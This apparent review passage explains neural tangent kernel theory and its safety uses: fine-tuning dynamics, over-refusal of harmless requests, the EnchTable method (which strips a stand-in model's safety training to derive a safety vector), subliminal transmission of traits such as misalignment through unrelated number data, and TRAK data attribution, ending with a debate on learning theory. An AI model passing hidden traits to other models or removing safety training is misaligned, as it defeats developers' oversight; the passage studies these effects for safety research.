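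However, a few large eigenvalues can dominate the cosine similarity. For handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. Removing the second of these eigenmodes completely would leave a cosine similarity above 0.999. A high value is therefore weak evidence about small eigenmodes, where a rare behaviour could lie.

### How learning one answer changes another

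Even when the kernel changes, it gives the effect of a single small training step. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this to study language models. A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and then converts the logits to probabilities. Suppose it takes one step with learning rate $\eta$ on input $x_u$ with correct answer $y_u$. The log probabilities $\log\pi$ of its answers to another input $x_o$ then change by

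$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u).$$

The vector $G$ is the model's error on the training example, its predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. $K$ is the empirical NTK of the logits and determines how much of the correction carries over to $x_o$. The matrix $A$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The formula's error is of order $\eta^2$ at any network width.

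Suppose a model gives "comply" and "refuse" a probability of 50% each on two different requests. A developer trains it to refuse the first request, so the error on each answer is 0.5. If the kernel between that request and itself, multiplied by the learning rate, is 0.4, one training step raises the logit for "refuse" by 0.2 and lowers the logit for "comply" by 0.2. The probability of refusing the first request rises to 60%. If the kernel between the two requests is a quarter as large, the logits for the second request move by 0.05 each, and the probability of refusing it rises to 52%, even though the developer didn't train the model on it.

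To follow training over many steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that a training example's relative influence on other inputs stays roughly stable. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel, and they support it with experiments. They then fine-tuned open models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 example conversations and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of answers. Paraphrases of the correct answer became more likely at first, because they were similar to it under the kernel, and less likely later, as probability concentrated on the exact wording in the data.

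By contrast, the probability of answers to other questions in the training set kept rising, even when paired with questions they did not fit. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be how fine-tuning encourages some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned for another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on human preferences between pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If training goes on too long, both answers become less likely. Ren and Sutherland traced this puzzling drop to what they call the squeezing effect.

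The effect occurs even in a model with only three possible answers. Suppose their probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, the logits are the only parameters, and one gradient step with learning rate 1 lowers the third answer's log-probability. The step changes the logits by 0.90, 0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second answer has lost about half its probability, although the step targeted only the third. If the second answer was the preferred one, DPO also pushes it up, but that may not be enough to make up for the loss.

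Ren and Sutherland proved the effect for logistic regression, where such a calculation is exact. They also observed it in language models. During eight epochs of DPO, the log probability of the model's own most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the probabilities of the other answers they tracked fell.

To remedy this, they included the rejected answers in the fine-tuning before DPO, so that these answers would no longer be so unlikely when DPO pushed them down. This made the model slightly worse before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers over the normally trained model's 69% of the time, and Claude 60% of the time.

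Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extended the formula to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applied the formula to models that process images and found that the squeezing effect arises when the rejected answers are too easy to recognize as bad. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) used it to study how fine-tuning makes models forget what they knew.

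Two applications concern safety training directly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) deals with over-refusal, where a safety-trained model also rejects harmless requests. It uses the formula to analyse how training on one prompt affects only the first token of the response to another, and approximates the kernel to save memory.

*EnchTable* (2025) tries to restore models' safety behaviour after further fine-tuning. It fine-tunes a stand-in model on harmful requests and responses to remove its safety training, then uses the result to derive a "safety vector", a change in the weights that it can add to other models. It keeps this fine-tuning close to the linearized model because earlier work found that linearized changes interfere less when combined. The theory guides the design but does not guarantee that the combined model is safe. There seem to be no public reports of developers using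 these kernel methods on deployed models.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A first-order argument of the same kind gives a proof about subliminal learning, a more surprising risk. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a language model with a particular trait, such as a preference for owls, generate sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on these numbers also came to prefer owls. Misalignment could pass from one model to another in the same way. They did not see this effect when the two models had different base models.

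Their theorem considers a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small step $\Delta\theta_T=-\varepsilon\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ to lower some loss $L_T$, for instance one that rewards liking owls. The student then takes a step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on those inputs with respect to the parameters. To first order, the teacher's outputs have changed by $J\Delta\theta_T$. With squared error and learning rate $\eta$, the student's step is

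$$\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Delta\theta_S\cdot\Delta\theta_T\approx\eta\,\|J\Delta\theta_T\|^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The student never moves against the teacher's step. Unless the product is zero, a small enough imitation step also lowers the loss $L_T$, even if the inputs are unrelated to owls. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ is the empirical NTK on the imitation inputs. The argument holds without infinite width or a fixed kernel, but it requires the shared starting point, because otherwise the teacher's step would give little information about where the student should move.

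The proof covers one small training step, whereas the language models trained for many steps on sampled text. It helps explain the experimental result but doesn't predict how strongly a trait will pass on. The result matters for safety because a developer cannot rely on reading the training data for signs of a bad trait when another copy of the same base model generated it.

### Tracing an output back to its training data

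If a model does something harmful, its developers may want to know which training examples were responsible. Data attribution methods score each training example by its influence on a chosen output. The most direct way to compute these scores is to retrain the model on many subsets of the data, but accurate scores can require tens of thousands of training runs.

With a fixed kernel, the effect of removing a training input can be computed without retraining. In the earlier worked example, kernel regression trained on input A with label 1 and input B with label 0 predicted 0.83 for input C. Without A the prediction would be 0, and without B it would be $1.5/2=0.75$. Each input's score is the drop in the prediction when it is removed, about 0.83 for A and 0.08 for B. B raises the output on C although its label is 0, because A's coefficient has to grow to offset the correction needed to fit B.

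Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, applied this idea to ordinary networks. The name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", where the "after kernel" is the empirical NTK after training. TRAK computes the gradient of the model's output for each training example and compresses it by random projection to a shorter list of numbers $\phi(x_i)$. It then treats the network as a logistic regression on these features, for which statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving out an example. Apart from a correction for examples that strongly affect their own prediction, the score of example $i$ for an output on $x$ is

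$$\phi(x)^{\top}\big(\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi(x_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

Each row of $\Phi$ contains the features of one training example, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. The diagonal matrix $R$ contains the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$. A training example gets a high score if its gradient resembles that of the output in question and the model has not fully fitted the example.

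Park and colleagues also introduced a test for such scores. They add up the scores of the examples in a random subset, train a model on that subset, and compare the sum with the model's output. They repeat this for many subsets and compute the rank correlation between the sums and the outputs, so the sums only have to put the outputs in the right order. In the worked example, the sum for A alone is 0.83, while the model's prediction is 0.75. For B alone the values are 0.08 and 0, and for both together they are 0.92 and 0.83. All three sums are too high, but they rank the predictions correctly.

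By this measure, TRAK did as well as a retraining-based method on an image classifier and a small language model, and it was 100 to 1,000 times faster. Earlier gradient-based methods were as fast as TRAK but much worse at predicting the outputs.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) later gave a theory of TRAK's errors. Replacing the network with its linearized version causes a substantial error, but the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error, but the random projection can add a lot, and if it has too few dimensions, TRAK may no longer find the influential examples reliably. The main results assume fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't cover the heavily overparameterized networks for which theorists developed the tangent kernel.

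*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used TRAK to score 80 million training examples, with three trained models and projections to 15,360 dimensions, and used such scores to select training data for language models with 760 million parameters. Data selection only requires scores that help pick good data, but a safety investigation has to judge whether certain examples caused a certain behaviour, which is more difficult.

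Results on language models are less consistent than those from TRAK's first tests. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best at all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. The ranking also depended on the details of each test. TRAK is still a common reference point, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares several versions of it with other gradient-based methods.

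### Estimating outputs from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, works on a related problem without the tangent kernel. It looks for ways to estimate a network's average output from its weights, with less computation than running the network on many sampled inputs. Such methods could help with behaviour too rare to appear in a sample. Networks with random weights are a natural test case because wide layers in these networks follow simple statistics, as in the calculations behind the neural network Gaussian process. The tangent kernel is not needed for this test case because it describes how outputs change during training, and these networks are untrained.

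## Was infinite-width theory a dead end or a first stage?

Hardly anyone disputes the theorems about infinitely wide networks. The disagreement is about whether these limits describe the networks people train, whether the results are useful, and whether they bear on AI safety. Several people in the debate answered yes to one of these questions and no to another.

### A dismissal and its replies

Jesse Hoogland, an alignment researcher, wrote *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023) to keep others from wasting their time. Hoogland accused learning theorists of competing over bounds that are uninformative about systems of interest, and dismissed the tangent kernel while leaving the reasons for a later post: "Also, the NTK is bad. Get over it." Hoogland wanted a theory of learning, which could help alignment researchers design experiments and interpretability tools, but expected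 it to come from singular learning theory (SLT), which studies the structure of individual models.

The commenter interstice, who had criticized the kernel in 2021 for leaving out feature learning, now defended it, arguing that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks and that SLT had so far done less of this than the NTK. Hoogland agreed that the post did not contain enough evidence for SLT, and said this was why it was only the first of six. Another commenter, Ege Erdil, was not impressed by either side, because deep learning theories had mostly explained what practitioners had already seen. Erdil was waiting for one that predicted something new.

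The kernel has some successes by interstice's standard. For instance, it predicted the training curves of very wide networks on small datasets, though it underestimates how much ordinary networks gain from more data.

### What singular learning theory offers instead

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Such solutions can take up far more of parameter space than others. Suppose two models must learn to output zero on every input. The first computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and the second computes $a\,w\,x$, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Their mean squared errors are $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and $(aw)^2$. If we draw each parameter uniformly between −1 and 1, the error is below 0.0001 about 0.008% of the time for the first model and 5.6% for the second. Both models have two parameters,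 but the second has a small error whenever either $a$ or $w$ is small.

As the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, these probabilities fall roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, with $\lambda=1$ for the sum and $\lambda=\tfrac12$ for the product. The number $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. After $n$ training examples, the log probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the region around a solution with average loss $L$ is about

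$$-nL-\lambda\log n,$$

up to smaller terms. Between two solutions that fit equally well, the learner prefers the one with the smaller $\lambda$. This gives SLT a measure of complexity for a particular solution, which is what attracted Hoogland.

SLT also relies on a limit, but it fixes the number of parameters and lets the amount of data grow without bound, whereas the tangent-kernel limit fixes the data and lets the network grow. In 2026, commenters on a post by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, argued about whether SLT had explained why networks trained by stochastic gradient descent generalize. One reader thought it had. A defender of SLT disagreed, saying that SLT shows only that very large models need not generalize badly under Bayesian learning. Gradient descent is a different procedure, the defender said, and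 showing that models can generalize does not explain why they do.

A critic added that infinite data is the opposite of the overparameterized case people want to understand. The defender answered that such approximations often work well at moderate $n$, and that experiments have to show where. The critic's main question was whether the terms SLT keeps are larger than the ones it drops when a network has many more parameters than examples.

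Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on mean-field theory, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that they often are not. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee SLT's prediction grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The prediction also requires the degeneracy to be exact. If an imperfection adds even a tiny multiple of $a^2+w^2$ to the error in the example above, only $a=w=0$ remains a perfect solution, and $\lambda$ is 1 again in the limit of infinite data.

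One of Vaintrob's two examples is modular addition, the clock arithmetic often used to study grokking. A mean-field calculation predicted how a Bayesian learner would behave on this task, and experiments confirmed the prediction. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the solution is spread over a huge region and no single degenerate point dominates. The other example, which Vaintrob considers particularly damaging, is splitting a weight matrix into a product of two smaller ones. SLT's prediction treats the matrix's weaker components as exactly zero and the rest as clearly larger, but in trained networks the components' strengths fall off gradually.

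Vaintrob still admires SLT researchers' measurements of trained networks. In one study that Vaintrob co-authored, an estimate of $\lambda$ tracked the complexity of the algorithm a network had learned. But Vaintrob thinks such measurements would make sense without SLT's limit.

Even if Hoogland was right about the tangent kernel, infinite width may still have been the right idea. On modular addition, the infinite-width limit in which neurons move does better than SLT, according to Vaintrob, while the tangent kernel fails to find the right algorithm.

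### The lazy limit as a solved case

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) makes the fullest case that infinite-width theory was a first stage. Its 14 authors believe that a science they call learning mechanics is emerging, and they expect it to resemble physics. They include Arthur Jacot and Blake Bordelon, who worked on the fixed kernel and on the equations for evolving kernels.

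Physics students start with the hydrogen atom because it can be solved exactly, then go on to atoms that can't. Simon and colleagues give linearized networks a similar role. They acknowledge that these networks learn no features, overestimate how much data a network needs, and avoid the non-convex optimization that makes deep learning puzzling. They conclude that the tangent-kernel limit is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study. But working out that limit, and then finding one that behaved differently, exposed the contrast between lazy training and feature learning. The same contrast appears in finite networks when experimenters change the output scale. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to a material that springs back after a small force but changes its internal structure under a large one.

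Their argument for limits in general starts from the size of current models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many to follow individually. Physicists had the same problem with gases, and derived the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles. The law still describes real gases well.

Many theorists hope that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. If it is true, finite size should generally make a network worse and only save data, memory and computing time. A general benefit from finite size that could not be had in any other way would refute the hypothesis. Vyas and colleagues' small image classifier eventually got worse as they widened it, but it was approaching the lazy limit, so the result counts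 against that limit and not necessarily against the hypothesis. Simon and colleagues also note that infinitely large models with a fixed dataset cannot reproduce the way loss falls as model size grows, so some questions require limits in which data and model grow together.

Huang and Deng (2026) reached a similar verdict in their November review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. They call the tangent kernel elegant but "conceptually limited" and point out that no quantitative theory yet describes the crossover between lazy training and feature learning at realistic widths. They expect a hierarchy of theories, each valid in its own range, instead of a single theory of deep learning. The tangent kernel would keep a place in that hierarchy as the description of networks that learn no features.

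### Has anyone been able to use it?

In April 2026, Chan reviewed Simon and colleagues' paper in *Quick Paper Review* and found it more convincing that there would be some theory than that the theory would be broad or useful. Chan wrote that most research in learning mechanics had so far mainly led to more research of the same kind, which explained known phenomena. The main exception was μP, the rule for carrying settings from small networks to large ones, but Chan thought engineers could have found such rules by experiment or from simple toy models. Engineers had also told Chan that academic theory of this kind was not useful in practice for large language models.

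Simon and colleagues list more uses, including optimizers and the data attribution method TRAK. They call these "local theories" of parts of the system and argue they can help long before anyone can explain a whole language model. The wide adoption of μP supports this argument, although later experiments found that μP often works for reasons other than those originally given.

Vaintrob thought that Chan was asking for results too early. In the comments on Chan's earlier post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Vaintrob imagined people before the Second World War trying to predict whether the sun would destroy the earth. Their physics consisted of a few solved cases such as hydrogen, some limits, and rough rules, and explained only some of what they observed. Dismissing it for that reason would have been a mistake, because the pieces later combined into a theory that physicists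 could use to answer the question.

Chan replied that the physicists of the time were much further along. By the late 1920s they knew that the sun contained hydrogen and helium, and Arthur Eddington had proposed that its energy came from the mass lost when hydrogen turned into helium. Deep learning theory has regularities, such as the steady fall of loss with scale, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems. Chan wanted more research on theory, but thought the aims of learning mechanics had become too modest to be interesting.

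A few days after the review, Chan partly took this back. Chan had associated infinite-width theory mainly with the tangent kernel and the Gaussian process of untrained networks, and had credited μP to the genius of one person, Greg Yang. After rereading the papers, Chan realized that Yang had built on earlier work, including studies of how signals pass through deep random networks. Chan now saw mean-field theory and Tensor Programs as part of a research tradition that had made cumulative progress and whose predictions had been confirmed in practice. Chan used to suggest SLT, among other topics, to mathematically minded newcomers who asked what to study, but would now suggest this tradition first.

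The retraction was limited, since Chan still considered it far from established that a theory would explain why overparameterized networks generalize, why certain architectures work, or which features a network learns.

### Is the missing piece in the data?

One commenter on Chan's review instead took the theory's weak connection to frontier models as evidence that the important complexity is in the data, since even sophisticated theories of the learning process have trouble with these models. With a worse theory, the commenter argued, nobody could tell whether to blame the theory or the choice of subject. The commenter compared this to the physics of single neurons, which helps show how much of the brain's complexity must come from its larger organization.

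As an example of what is missing, the commenter pointed out that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. But we have no principled way to work that out in advance from the tasks' loss functions alone.

Chan gave three answers. First, theorists had sophisticated mathematics in 2016 too, and the random-label experiment had already shown that an explanation of generalization must refer to what the network is asked to learn, so the later work deserved little credit for showing this again. Second, the useful insights did not require heavy mathematics. Toy models of how networks store more features than they have neurons had led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading developer uses in production. Third, if theories of learning had been no use, Chan saw little reason to expect a theory of data to do better. A rock learns nothing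 from any dataset, because how a system generalizes depends on its own inductive bias as well as on the data.

The solved case gives both of them some support. The test error of kernel regression depends on the kernel, which comes from the network, and on the inputs and the target, which come from the task. For text, nobody can write down a mathematical description of the inputs or the target. Simon and colleagues also want both kinds of theory and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, written by a researcher in the programme, is sympathetic but reports no satisfying theory of data so far. The closest candidate its writer knows is the study of targets that depend on a single direction of the input, which is very far from language.

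### What would it do for safety?

Simon and colleagues include rigorous foundations for AI safety among the goals of learning mechanics. They argue that regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory of training could support interpretability. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden responses, and a theory might show when that assumption holds.

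However, the programme favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. This is understandable after years of bounds that were vacuous or required unrealistically wide networks, and experiments can refute a precise prediction. But focusing on averages gives up much of what someone seeking guarantees would want. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that trained models will misbehave on an average of 0.1% of inputs. Every training run might produce a model with that rate, or one run in a thousand might produce a model that always misbehaves and the rest never do. Knowing the spread between runs would distinguish these cases, but it still wouldn't identify the inputs that cause misbehaviour.

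A sufficiently detailed prediction can yield a guarantee, as in the certificates against data poisoning. But learning mechanics mostly aims to predict coarse statistics such as the overall loss, which can't be used to find the worst attack. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many handcrafted or special cases, and a deliberate attack could well be one of them.

Chan objected that learning mechanics does not try to discover the algorithms that a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues would largely accept this division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they place their own work furthest from psychology. Their answer to Chan is that these levels of study depend on each other. Two of their ten open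 problems, whether training minimizes some definable kind of complexity and how to define a feature, are close to questions that alignment researchers ask.

The partial retraction did not change Chan's mind about safety. A commenter objected that μP only keeps the size of a network's internal signals stable and could hardly lead to a deep understanding relevant to safety. Chan agreed that μP by itself was not relevant, but saw it as evidence that deep learning theory could produce something that works.

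SLT's supporters aim at safety more directly. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Hoogland compared AI to early steam engines, which engineers needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters, and presented SLT as a way to relate training data to the structures that form inside a model. That is closer to what an auditor needs than a scaling rule is. interstice's 2023 reply concerned how well each theory predicts real networks, so it does not count against this aim. But an auditor could rely on SLT only if its approximations hold for networks of realistic size, and Vaintrob disputes that they do.
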